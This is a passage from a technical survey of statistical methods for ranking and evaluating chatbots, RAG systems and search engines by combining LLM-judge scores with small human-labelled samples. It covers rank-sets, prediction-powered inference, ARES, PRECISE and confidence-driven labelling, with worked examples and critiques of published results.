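| A | 0.60 | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 0.54 | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 0.47 | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 0.33 | A, B, C | none | 4 |

A is clearly better than C, but B is indistinguishable from both. Shared ranks cannot represent this case. The rank-sets leave three of the 24 possible orders: A-B-C-D, A-C-B-D and B-A-C-D.

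Readers often only want to know which chatbots are among the best few. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses rank-sets to sort models into three groups: certainly in the top K, certainly outside it, and unresolved. In this example, with K = 2, A is in the top two, D is outside it, and B and C are unresolved.

### What the guarantee covers

The user chooses a coverage level 1 − α, such as 95%. As the number of human votes grows without limit, the probability that all the rank-sets contain the true ranks at once is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α. The true ranks are based on the win probabilities that an unlimited supply of human votes would give. If two chatbots are exactly equal, both positions count as true and the rank-sets must include both.

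The guarantee applies to all the rank-sets jointly, so with α = 0.05, at most 5% of repeated experiments should produce a leaderboard with at least one wrong rank-set. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend joint coverage for decisions that depend on the order of several models. If only one model's position matters, it is enough for that model's rank-set to have the right coverage by itself.

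A rank-set can miss a chatbot's true rank only if the method puts some pair of chatbots in the wrong order. That requires the whole ellipsoid to lie on the wrong side of the surface where the two are equal, so it cannot contain the true point. In the limit, the ellipsoid misses the true point 5% of the time. It can also miss without reversing any pair, so the rank-sets should be right more often than the ellipsoid is. This argument holds for any judge, since a poor one only makes the sets wider, but it requires the prompts and votes to be independent draws from fixed distributions.

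A guarantee that holds only in the limit is weak, because with unlimited votes an ordinary numbered list would also be correct, unless two chatbots were exactly equal. Rank-sets are useful because they are supposed to be correct with a few hundred or a few thousand votes, and that depends on the ellipsoid being the right size for that many votes. Chatzi and colleagues leave a guarantee for finite samples to future work.

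### The test on twelve chatbots

Chatzi and colleagues started from 33,481 Chatbot Arena votes by 13,383 people. They removed toxic prompts and longer conversations, and kept twelve chatbots, every pair of which had at least 96 votes. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 1 to small open models such as Alpaca 13B. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus judged the same answers, each replying "A" or "B" for the better one, or "C" for a tie. The final dataset had 14,947 comparisons, each with one human vote and three judge votes.

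In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 6,336 comparisons, 96 for every pair, and built rank-sets in four ways:

- from all 6,336 human votes, as the baseline
- from one judge's votes on all 6,336 comparisons
- from a human sample alone, usually 990 votes, or 15 per pair
- from that human sample and one judge's votes combined

Nobody knows the true ranking of these chatbots, so Chatzi and colleagues could not measure coverage directly. Instead, they measured agreement with the all-human baseline in two ways. The stricter measure, baseline coverage, is the share of repetitions in which every chatbot's rank-set contains its entire baseline rank-set. The looser one, baseline intersection, only requires the two sets to overlap for every chatbot. For example, if the baseline set is 2–3 and the method's set is 3–5, they intersect because both include 3, but the method's set does not cover the baseline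 set because it lacks 2.

Baseline intersection, the looser measure, can count a contradiction as agreement. Suppose that among three chatbots the baseline orders only one pair, placing A above C, and the other method orders only that pair but places C above A. The baseline's rank sets for A, B and C are then 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, and the other method's are 2–3, 1–3 and 1–2. Each chatbot's two sets overlap, although the methods contradict each other on the only pair they order. Chatzi and colleagues describe baseline intersection as showing how often some ranking fits both methods, but no ranking does here, because A and C would both have to be second.

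Very wide rank-sets would also intersect nearly every time, so Chatzi and colleagues plotted how often the sets intersected against their average size, for ten values of α from 0.01 to 0.4. Judge votes alone did far worse than the other methods, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Adding GPT-4 or Claude 3 votes to the 990 human votes gave a better combination of size and intersection than the human votes alone. GPT-4 votes helped most and GPT-3.5 votes least.

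They also looked at which position appeared most often in each chatbot's rank-sets at α = 0.05. For rank-sets from GPT-4's votes alone, this position differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. For the combined rank-sets, it differed for 3. The counts were also 7 and 3 with each of the other two judges.

The human samples ranged from 66 votes (one per pair of chatbots) to 2,970 (45 per pair). Adding votes helped a lot at first, then less as the sample grew.

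### Are the rank-sets wide enough?

The paper's formula for the covariance matrix makes the ellipsoid too small. In calculating the variance of a chatbot's win rate, it divides by the square of the total number of votes, when it should divide by the square of the number of votes that chatbot took part in. With twelve chatbots that meet equally often, each takes part in a sixth of the votes, so the variances are 36 times too small and the gap needed to separate two chatbots is 6 times too small. The formula is correct for two chatbots, since both take part in every vote.

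The effect on the rank-sets would be large. If win probabilities are around 0.4, 990 human votes can separate two of the twelve chatbots only when their estimates differ by at least about 25 points. The printed formula would require a difference of only 4 points.

The experiment's code may differ from the printed formula, but the results look like what an ellipsoid that is too small would produce. Baseline coverage was very low for every method, including human votes alone. With the correct variance, the 6,336 baseline votes separate chatbots about 10 points apart. For the human sample to separate a pair that the baseline does not, the pair's gap would have to differ by at least 15 points, or about three standard errors, between the two sets of votes. That should be rare, so the human-only sets should nearly always contain the baseline sets.

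A simulation suggests the same. Chatzi and colleagues invented true win probabilities for eight chatbots, simulated 50,000 votes and measured coverage against a 90% target. Coverage rose with the number of human votes and was higher with a better judge. They take the rise as support for the theorem, but a correctly sized ellipsoid should reach 90% at any reasonably large number of human votes, whatever the judge. The plain ranking also becomes more accurate as votes accumulate.

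The simulation shows that judge votes do badly on their own. Chatzi and colleagues made three judges by adding random errors of up to 5, 10 or 30 points to the true win probabilities. Rank-sets built only from these judges' votes covered the true ranking in 38%, 13% and 0% of 300 repetitions, respectively. An ellipsoid of the right size would have raised the first two figures but not removed the judges' bias.

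### Small and wrong, or wide and unhelpful

On their poster, Chatzi and colleagues describe the combined rank-sets as "correct but larger" than those from judge votes alone. The combined sets are larger because they account for uncertainty about the judge's bias, which only the 990 human votes can measure.

At the correct size, such sets can be too wide to be informative. Suppose the twelve win probabilities are evenly spread from 0.15 to 0.60, which puts neighbours 4 points apart. If two chatbots must differ by 25 points to be separated, the best one could hold any rank from 1 to 7, and the sixth could hold any rank at all. A judge whose votes correlate at 0.45 with human votes, about the level implied by Boyeau and colleagues' results, would reduce the required gap only to about 23 points.

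Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 60% makes the sets only a little smaller, because it reduces the necessary gap by less than a quarter. Real leaderboards also have wide rank-sets. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's rank-set ran from 1 to 29.

### A cheaper way to compare all pairs

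Part of this width is unnecessary, because the ellipsoid covers every possible comparison of the win probabilities, including whether the average of A and B is higher than C, while a ranking needs only comparisons between pairs. Even the simple Bonferroni correction, applied to the difference between every two chatbots, requires a smaller gap than the ellipsoid does, although Chatzi and colleagues count it as an advantage that their single ellipsoid needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The table gives the number of standard errors that must separate two chatbots at 95% joint confidence.

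| Chatbots | Ellipsoid | Bonferroni over all pairs | Extra votes the ellipsoid needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.08 | 2.64 | 36% |
| 12 | 4.59 | 3.37 | 85% |
| 20 | 5.60 | 3.65 | 136% |
| 50 | 8.22 | 4.10 | 301% |

PP-Rank, the method in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, improves on Bonferroni by using the covariance matrix. It simulates errors for all the scores and finds the multiplier that exceeds the largest pairwise error in the desired share of draws. With twelve independent and equally precise estimates, the multiplier would be about 3.27. Using this method instead of the ellipsoid improves precision as much as nearly doubling the number of human votes.

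The PP-Rank experiment ranked ten models using 10,000 votes and 30,000 judge-only prompts, with a reward model standing in for the human voters. Adding judge votes reduced the average width of the 90% rank-sets from 2.07 to 1.87 and raised the share of trials with exactly the right estimated order from 29% to 36%. The benefit was greater when the goal was only to find the best model and the platform chose pairs for that purpose. PP-Rank then correctly certified the best model, and excluded the other nine, in 74% of trials, compared with 52% using human votes alone. Both methods use the pairwise construction, so the gains come from the judge.

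PP-Rank's weights for unevenly sampled pairs also matter, and Chatzi and colleagues' method has none. Under a rule that mostly matched the current top five models, 90% intervals from ordinary PPI++ almost never contained the true value for the worst-covered pair. Under a rule modelled on Arena's 2025 practice, they contained it 17% of the time. PP-Rank's coverage stayed at 87–88%. The problem doesn't arise in Chatzi and colleagues' experiment because every pair has the same number of votes, but votes on a live leaderboard are usually uneven.

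### Which uncertainty the ranks include

Even a correct rank-set covers only the kind of variation that the analyst allowed for. Neuhof and Benjamini, whose earlier work supplied the technique for Chatzi and colleagues' proof, ranked 15 models in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026). They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had each model's answers to 100 questions per subject, with each question worded in 100 ways. They built rank intervals from tests on every pair of models.

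When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects they might have tested, the average scores stayed the same while the ranks overlapped, and any of three models could be fourth. Answers within a subject tend to be correlated, so 10,000 of them carry less information about a new subject than 10,000 independent answers would. Chatbot votes can have the same problem. People in Chatzi and colleagues' original data cast about 2.5 votes each, and if individual voters have consistent tastes, treating their votes as independent would make the rank-sets too narrow.

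With a very large sample, tests can separate models whose difference is too small to matter. To avoid this, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, and separating two models only if the data show a larger difference. The margin deliberately makes the rank-sets wider.

The order of the chatbots can also vary by prompt, and a single ranking averages over that variation. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each chatbot's Bradley-Terry score depend on the prompt and fitted the model to about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order of five chatbots changed with prompt length. Their rank-sets were narrow for short prompts but widened with length until the votes no longer supported a clear order among several of the chatbots.

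## Ranking search and question-answering systems with a few hundred human labels

Developers of search systems usually want to know whether each result is relevant, rather than which of two answers people prefer, and they often compare many versions of one system. Two methods apply prediction-powered inference here. ARES grades retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents and write an answer from them. PRECISE estimates the share of a search engine's top results that are relevant.

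### How ARES trains its judges

ARES is an early application, released in the same year that PPI appeared in *Science*. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, score a RAG system on three criteria: whether the passage it found is relevant to the question, whether its answer is faithful to that passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. The pipeline has four steps:

1. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model, reads passages from the document collection and writes questions and answers about them. ARES drops a question if searching for it doesn't return the original passage first.
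2. ARES adds wrong examples. Half are easy, such as a random passage, and half are hard, such as another passage from the same document or an answer written to contradict the passage.
3. These examples train three small classifiers, one for each criterion, which serve as the judges.
4. The judges label each system's outputs, and PPI corrects the averages using a human sample of at least 150 items. ARES ranks the systems by the midpoints of their confidence intervals.

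The human sample also determines when the judges' training stops. This is a mild form of the double use that Arawjo warns against.

### How much the correction improved the ranking

Saad-Falcon and colleagues created nine mock systems whose true order they knew by mixing right and wrong examples to give success rates of 70%, 72.5% and so on up to 90%. They did this for six datasets and two criteria, passage relevance and answer relevance, for twelve tests in total. They measured each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so one swapped pair gives a tau of 0.94 and two give 0.89.

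| Method | Human labels used for scoring | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, 150 per system | 1,350 | 0.83 |
| RAGAS, an earlier tool that prompts GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 judge with PPI | 300 | 0.86 |
| ARES judges without PPI | 0 | 0.88 |
| ARES judges with PPI | 300 | 0.92 |

Most of the advantage over the other methods comes from the trained judges, which beat the corrected GPT-3.5 judge even without PPI. In eight of the twelve tests, the correction fixed the order of one pair of systems. It changed nothing in the other four, two of which already had perfect rankings. On ten real RAG systems, tau ranged from 0.82 to 1.0 with the correction and from 0.73 to 1.0 without it.

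With fewer labels, the correction often made the rankings worse. Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the size of the human sample on three of the datasets. With 150 labels, their recommended minimum, the corrected ranking was worse than the uncorrected one in three of six tests and better in one. The software's page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives a minimum of 50 labels and an ideal of several hundred. With 50, all six corrected rankings were worse than the uncorrected ones.

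### One human sample for nine systems

These changes in the ranking are puzzling. Plain PPI adds the gap between human and judge scores, H − j, to the judge's average for each system. If all nine systems share one human sample, they all get the same correction, and their order can't change. Either the correction differed between systems or the judges did, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't explain which. The answer affects their claim that ARES needs 78% fewer labels than human evaluation. That figure comes from comparing 300 labels with 1,350, but if each system had its own 300, ARES would have used 2,700.

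A shared correction can also leave the scores wrong while the order is right. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and 80% of the outputs in the human sample are good. The judge's average on that sample is 68%, so the correction adds 12 points to every system:

| True success rate | Judge's average | After the shared correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 74% |
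| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% |

The ranking is correct, but the scores for the best and worst systems are each off by 4 points, and more labels would not help. ARES's intervals for the real systems averaged 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance. An interval of either width centred on 74% would exclude the true value of 70%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the intervals for the real systems contained the true value more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten systems, three datasets and two criteria give only 60 intervals, and systems evaluated with the same human labels have errors in common.

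The intervals are also not always narrower than those from human labels alone. Socket's *ARES* page reproduces a sample run from the software's documentation, with 300 human labels, 4,421 judged items and a judge that was right 79% of the time. The interval was 11.7 points wide, from 54.7% to 66.4%. With 300 human labels alone, the usual formula gives an interval at most 11.3 points wide, whatever share of them is positive.

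The test of faithfulness was smaller, using two datasets of real answers with 200 human labels each. The estimates were 2.0 and 2.4 points from the true scores. Those results are good, but estimates from the 200 human labels alone would have standard errors of about 3.5 and 2.5 points on these datasets.

Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, tried the approach on a working assistant that answers an investment fund's questions about companies it may buy. They used PPI++, with GPT-4o as the judge. For relevance, combining the judge's scores with 29 or 30 human labels per topic gave estimates as precise as 29 to 32 human labels would give alone. For faithfulness, about 140 labels became equivalent to between 142 and 162. On IT questions, people rated 32% of the answers fully relevant, and the judge rated about twice as many fully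 relevant. In a simulation, the judge had to agree with people 93% of the time for 140 labels to be equivalent to 375. Martinon and colleagues warn that writing a judge prompt that achieves this can take longer than labelling more answers.

### From labelled documents to a score for each query

Search engines pose a further problem, because people label individual results while the usual metrics describe whole queries. One such metric, precision at K, is the share of the top K results that are relevant, averaged over queries. If three of the first four results for a query are relevant, its precision at 4 is 0.75.

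PPI needs a human score and a judge score for each query. The human score is easy to compute from the labels. The judge score is harder, because the judge gives each result a probability of being relevant. Boyeau and colleagues' general method for such judges averages the metric over every possible set of correct labels. A catalogue of C products, each either relevant or not, has 2^C possible sets, far too many to list when C is in the millions.

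Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, point out that precision at K depends only on the K results that the engine returned. That leaves 2^K patterns, or 16 for the top four results and 1,024 for the top ten. They compute each pattern's probability by treating the results as independent. Take K = 2 and a judge that gives the two results probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6:

| Relevant results | Probability | Precision at 2 |
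|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1 |
| First only | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0 |

The expected precision is 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.75, which is also the plain average of 0.9 and 0.6. The two match because precision at K is an average, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the results are independent. This metric can therefore be computed without listing the patterns. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, names the independence assumption as a limitation, but the assumption only matters for other metrics. For example, the chance that at least one of the two results is relevant is 0.96 if they are independent and 0.90 if the second is relevant only when the first is.

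Scoring whole queries also avoids overstating the sample size. Results for the same query tend to be good or bad together, so four labelled results for each of 100 queries count as 100 observations, not 400.

### What PRECISE gained on shopping searches

Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public set of Amazon searches with human relevance labels. They drew 30 queries as the human sample, had a model judge 60,000 others, and repeated this with 50 different human samples. The true precision at 4 was 89.7%.

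| Estimate of precision at 4 | Standard error | Worth in human-labelled queries | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 human-labelled queries alone | 4.45 points | 30 | none |
| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 points | 40 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 points | 48 | $946 |

Sonnet cut the standard error by 21% and the variance by 38%. This was equivalent to labelling 18 more queries and cost $946, or over $50 per query. Divekar and Majumder found that 3,000 judged queries work about as well as 60,000, as the variance formula predicts, and cost a twentieth as much.

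These figures are shaky, though. Another table in the same paper gives Sonnet's standard error with 60,000 queries as 4.45 points, no better than with the human labels alone. The test was also easier than real searches, because Divekar and Majumder dropped products that people had labelled as substitutes or complements and kept only clear matches and misses.

The average of a random human sample has no bias, so the 1.04 points of bias that the paper reports for it must be chance. An average over 50 draws can easily be off by that much. The paper also reports that Sonnet reduced this bias to 0.70 points, but the real reduction is relative to the judge alone, whose estimates on ESCI were clearly off.

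### The deployment at Amazon

Many customers of Amazon's shopping app in India type Hindi words in Latin script. Divekar and Majumder wanted to know whether a language model should rewrite these searches into English. They had 100 human-labelled queries, which took experts two hours to label, and 8,400 unlabelled ones. Their paper recommends about 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled. They compared the existing search with two kinds of rewriting, a basic one that translated and fixed typos, and an elaborate one that also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti".

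With partial matches counted as irrelevant, the corrected precision at 4 was 55.3% for the existing search, 60.3% for basic rewriting and 59.4% for elaborate rewriting. The published levels are disguised, so only the differences between them are meaningful. An experiment on live customers gave the same ranking. Basic rewriting raised daily sales by 4.07% and elaborate rewriting by 1.74%.

Divekar and Majumder take this as confirmation of the method. It does confirm that rewriting helped, which the human labels and the judge had each also shown on their own. The choice between the two kinds of rewriting is a harder test. This table gives the lead of basic over elaborate rewriting, in percentage points:

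| Partial matches count as | K | 100 human-labelled queries | Judge alone | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | 2 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant | 4 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Relevant | 1 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Relevant | 2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Relevant | 4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The human labels alone picked the eventual winner all six times, while the corrected estimates picked it three times. The leads are all small and the paper gives no intervals for them, so the human labels may have done better by chance. Still, the deployment offers no evidence that adding the judge improved the decision.

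### Right order or right interval

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call a ranking successful if tau exceeds 0.9. ARES met this threshold in seven of the twelve mock tests, up from five without the correction. Divekar and Majumder rely on the smaller standard error and the sales figures, and do not report coverage.

A judge can have a high tau even when its scores are inaccurate. In the ARES experiments, RAGAS judged the relevance of a passage correctly only 23% of the time on average, yet its rankings on that criterion had an average tau of 0.87 because its scores still rose with the quality of the system. Some judges pass the 0.9 threshold without correction. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), tau was between 0.90 and 0.93 on two metrics that reward placing relevant results near the top. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of searches in a specialised Portuguese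 collection, finds LLM judges usable for comparing systems on those metrics but inadequate for precision at 10, which is the kind of metric PRECISE estimates.

In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage of plain PPI intervals, with the open model Flan-UL2 as the judge. They scored BM25, a standard keyword search method, on a metric that adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives lower positions less weight. Over 500 repetitions, PPI reached 95% coverage with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries on one collection and fewer than 40 on the other. Bootstrapping the human labels alone, which means resampling them to estimate the uncertainty, took about 40 queries on the first collection and was still slightly below 95% with 100 on the second. The judge made the intervals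 more reliable but not narrower. The PPI intervals were wider than the bootstrap ones on the first collection and about as wide on the second.

In one case from the same experiments, the judge got even the order wrong. On the first collection, Oosterhuis and colleagues also scored a ranker that sorts documents by the judge's own labels. This ranker scored 12.8 with human labels and 23.7 with the judge's, while a perfect ranking scored 19.0 and 17.4. The judge overrated BM25 too, but only by 4.7 points, compared with 10.9 for the ranker that used its labels. A correction measured on BM25's results would therefore remove less than half of that ranker's error.

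## Using the judge's confidence to decide what people should label

When the human sample is a random draw, people spend much of their time confirming verdicts that the judge got right. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use the judge's own confidence to steer people toward the doubtful cases instead. They then weight the human labels so that this uneven choice doesn't bias the result. Their method, confidence-driven inference, has five steps:

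1. A language model labels every text, for example as polite or impolite.
2. A second prompt gives the model its own label and asks for the probability that the label is right.
3. Each text gets a chance of human labelling, π, which is higher when the model's label is more likely to be wrong. The chances add up to the number of human labels in the budget.
4. A weighted coin toss for each text decides whether a person labels it, so the budget holds only on average.
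5. The estimate combines the model's labels with the human corrections, dividing each correction by that text's π.

Write f for the judge's label, h for the human label, and ξ for the result of the coin toss, which is 1 if a person labels the text and 0 otherwise. For an average, such as a win rate, the estimator is

estimate = average over all texts of [λ × f + (h − λ × f) × ξ/π]

where λ is the weight on the judge's labels, as in PPI++. For other quantities, such as regression coefficients, losses take the place of labels, as they did in the Bradley-Terry fit.

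### Why each correction is divided by its chance

If a text has a 20% chance of being labelled by a person, its correction appears in about one in five repetitions, so inverse-probability weighting counts it five times when it does appear. Boyeau and colleagues' weights for uneven samples serve the same purpose, but here the evaluator sets the chances and so knows them exactly.

Take five invented answers, where 1 means acceptable, with a budget of two human labels and λ = 1:

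| Answer | Judge's label | Stated confidence | Human label, if collected | Chance of human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.8 |

The judge accepts four of the five answers, or 0.80, while people would accept two, or 0.40. The judge is wrong about answers 2 and 5, and each mistake should lower the estimate by 0.20. Answer 5 gets a human label in 80% of repetitions, so its correction is 0.20 divided by 0.8, or 0.25, which averages 0.20 over all repetitions. Answer 2 gets a human label in only 20% of repetitions, so its correction is 0.20 divided by 0.2, or 1.00, which also averages 0.20.

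| What the evaluator does | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Divides each correction by its own chance | 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Doesn't divide | 0.80 − 0.04 − 0.16 = 0.60 |
| Treats the labelled answers as a random sample, dividing every correction by 0.4 | 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.30 |

Leaving out the division means replacing the judge's label only where a human label exists, so the judge's mistakes on unchecked answers remain. Treating the labelled answers as a random sample overcorrects in this case, because the judge is wrong more often on them than on the full set.

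The correct version is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In this example it ranges from 0.80 to −0.45, mostly because of answer 2, which the judge got wrong with high confidence. With thousands of texts, most of this noise averages out, but confident mistakes remain the main source of imprecision.

### Choosing the chances

The sampling idea comes from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*. With λ = 1, they show that the variance of the estimate is

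(1/n) × [variance of h + average of (h − f)² × (1/π − 1)]

where n is the number of texts. The first term would remain even if people labelled everything. The second is the price of labelling only some texts, and it is large when the judge makes a big error on a text with a small π. For a fixed budget, the best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. With yes/no labels, this is the square root of the probability that the judge is wrong, so a text four times as likely to be wrong gets twice the chance. The chances in the five-answer example follow this rule.

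Suppose the judge is wrong on 4% of one half of the texts and 36% of the other half, and its confidence perfectly separates the two halves. The best rule labels the harder half three times as often, which saves a modest 20% of the human labels compared with uniform sampling. If the error rate is the same everywhere, uniform sampling is the best rule, so using the judge's confidence saves no labels.

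Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so Gligorić and colleagues estimate them as the human labels arrive. After about every 50 or 100 texts, they retrain a small model that predicts the judge's squared error from its stated confidence. The method still works if the judge is overconfident, for example if its stated confidence is 95% but it is right only 70% of the time, as long as it makes more mistakes when its confidence is lower. The estimate stays valid because each text's chance of being selected for human labeling depends only on labels collected earlier.

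No text may have a chance of zero. If answer 2 in the example had no chance of human labelling, its mistake would survive in every repetition and the average estimate would be 0.60. A tiny chance avoids this bias but can make the variance enormous, because at π = 0.01 a correction counts a hundred times. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

chance = (1 − τ) × π + τ × (budget/n)

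With a budget of 500 labels for 2,000 texts and τ = 0.5, every text has at least a 12.5% chance of being labelled, so no correction gets a weight above 8. If they have earlier labelled data, they pick the τ that would have given the smallest variance on it. Otherwise they fix τ in advance, for example at 0.5.

Mixing also offsets a simplification in Zrnic and Candès's method. For yes/no labels, they make the chance of labeling an item proportional to its estimated error probability instead of the square root of that probability. In the example with error rates of 4% and 36%, this would label the harder half nine times as often and save nothing compared with uniform sampling. Mixing with τ = 0.5 brings the saving back to 19%.

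They tested the method on surveys and protein data, using ordinary prediction models instead of language models. One test used a Pew Research Center survey on whether Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age and party, and the method mostly sought answers from people whose views were hard to predict. It needed about 25% fewer answers than uniform sampling with the same model, and its intervals were at least 10% narrower. When the model was trained on only 10 people, uneven sampling could do worse than uniform sampling. Retraining after every 100 answers fixed this, and the method then needed 30–35% fewer answers than uniform sampling.

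### What Gligorić and colleagues saved

They used three public datasets that people had already labelled, and hid most of the human labels. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, labelled 5,480 online requests as polite or impolite, 2,300 headlines by their stance on global warming, and 2,000 news articles as left, centre or right. From these labels they estimated five quantities:

- how hedging affects perceived politeness
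- how words such as "we" affect it
- how words such as "proven" change the odds that a headline treats global warming as serious
- the share of left-leaning articles
- the share of right-leaning articles

The table gives results over 100 repetitions with about 500 human labels and a coverage target of 90%. The gains are increases in effective sample size compared with using human labels alone, and the interval widths follow from them.

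| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform sampling | Interval, confidence-driven | Coverage, confidence-driven | Coverage, judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | +30% | −17% | 12% narrower | 95% | 52% |
| "We" | +319% | −8% | 51% narrower | 94% | 69% |
| Headlines | +103% | +14% | 30% narrower | 96% | 0% |
| Left-leaning share | +30% | +21% | 12% narrower | 97% | 2% |
| Right-leaning share | +64% | +61% | 22% narrower | 91% | 90% |

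To match 1,000 human labels, the method needed between about 250 and 750, or at least 25% fewer. It needed 200 fewer labels than uniform sampling for the headlines and 750 fewer for "we". With the older GPT-3.5 as the judge, the gains over human labels alone ranged from 17% to 321%.

Coverage is slightly inflated for the same reason as in Boyeau and colleagues' ImageNet test. With 500 of 2,000 texts labeled, this alone would raise the coverage of a 90% interval to about 94%.

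A judge's overall agreement with people does not guarantee correct estimates. GPT-4o agreed with people more on the headlines than on the other two datasets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. But estimates from its labels alone put the effect of words such as "proven" in the wrong direction, and none of their intervals contained the true value.

The comparison with uniform sampling overstates how much confidence helps, because the uniform version fixes λ at 1 while the confidence-driven version tunes it. The two losses under uniform sampling are the kind PPI++ was designed to prevent. For the politeness questions, the sampling rule also favours texts with more influence on the coefficient, which would help even without confidence scores. The two shares are the estimates most like a chatbot's win rate, which is also a simple average. For these shares, the method needed only about 7% and 2% fewer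 labels than uniform sampling, even with the advantage of a tuned λ.

### When confidence carries no information

Gligorić and colleagues also added random noise to GPT-4o's confidence in its headline labels. With the most noise, confidence was barely higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. Coverage stayed at 93–95% with 500 human labels. The theory predicts this because dividing by π works for any known chances of human labeling above zero.

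The theory also predicts that uninformative confidence saves nothing compared with uniform sampling at the same λ. But in the test, the gain over human labels alone barely fell, from 43% without noise to 41% with the most noise. Gligorić and colleagues attribute this to the tuning of λ. If they are right, confidence contributed very little even without noise. Tuning λ could turn the 3% loss under uniform sampling in this test into a gain of 20% or more, according to the formula for a simple average. The main results give a gain of 103% for the same task and budget, and the paper doesn't explain why it is only 43% here.

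Their abstract says the method is guaranteed to be no less accurate than human labels alone. This is true only if the human-only estimate uses the same uneven sample. They acknowledge later in the paper that badly chosen selection probabilities can make the result worse than an estimate from an ordinary random sample of human labels.

### How well confidence tracks agreement

An evaluator can get confidence from a judge by asking for a probability or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible replies. Gligorić and colleagues ask, because training on human feedback can make the second kind overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two on 490 pairs of answers. It groups the pairs by the judge's probability that answer A is better and counts how often A won:

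| Judge's probability for A | A won, stated probability | A won, reply probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 41% | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 53% | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 46% | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 76% | 61% |

Stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average, and reply probabilities by 27. In the top group, the reply probabilities averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time.

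Even the judge's stated probabilities are only a rough guide to where human labels are needed. The judge picked the wrong answer roughly 18% of the time when its stated probability was near either extreme, and it did little better than chance when the probability was in the middle. If half the pairs fell into each group, the square-root rule would need only about 5% fewer human labels than uniform sampling.

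Other work also finds that judges are overconfident, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes this as systematic. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on JudgeBench and found mismatches between confidence and accuracy in both high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts. Evaluators can recalibrate a judge with human labels, but may have to do so for each task. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies of judge confidence had not tested whether a simple recalibration fitted on one task works on another.

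### Grouping items instead

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use confidence more coarsely. Their method, StratPPI, sorts the items into groups before anyone labels them and draws a fixed number at random from each, so the budget is exact. It then applies PPI++ within each group:

estimate = sum over groups of w × [H + λ × (J − j)]

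Here w is the group's share of all items, and each group has its own H, J, j and λ. The groups can be based on any information available in advance. On real data, Fisch and colleagues use ten equal-sized groups by the judge's score, or one group per label if the judge gives only labels such as right and wrong.

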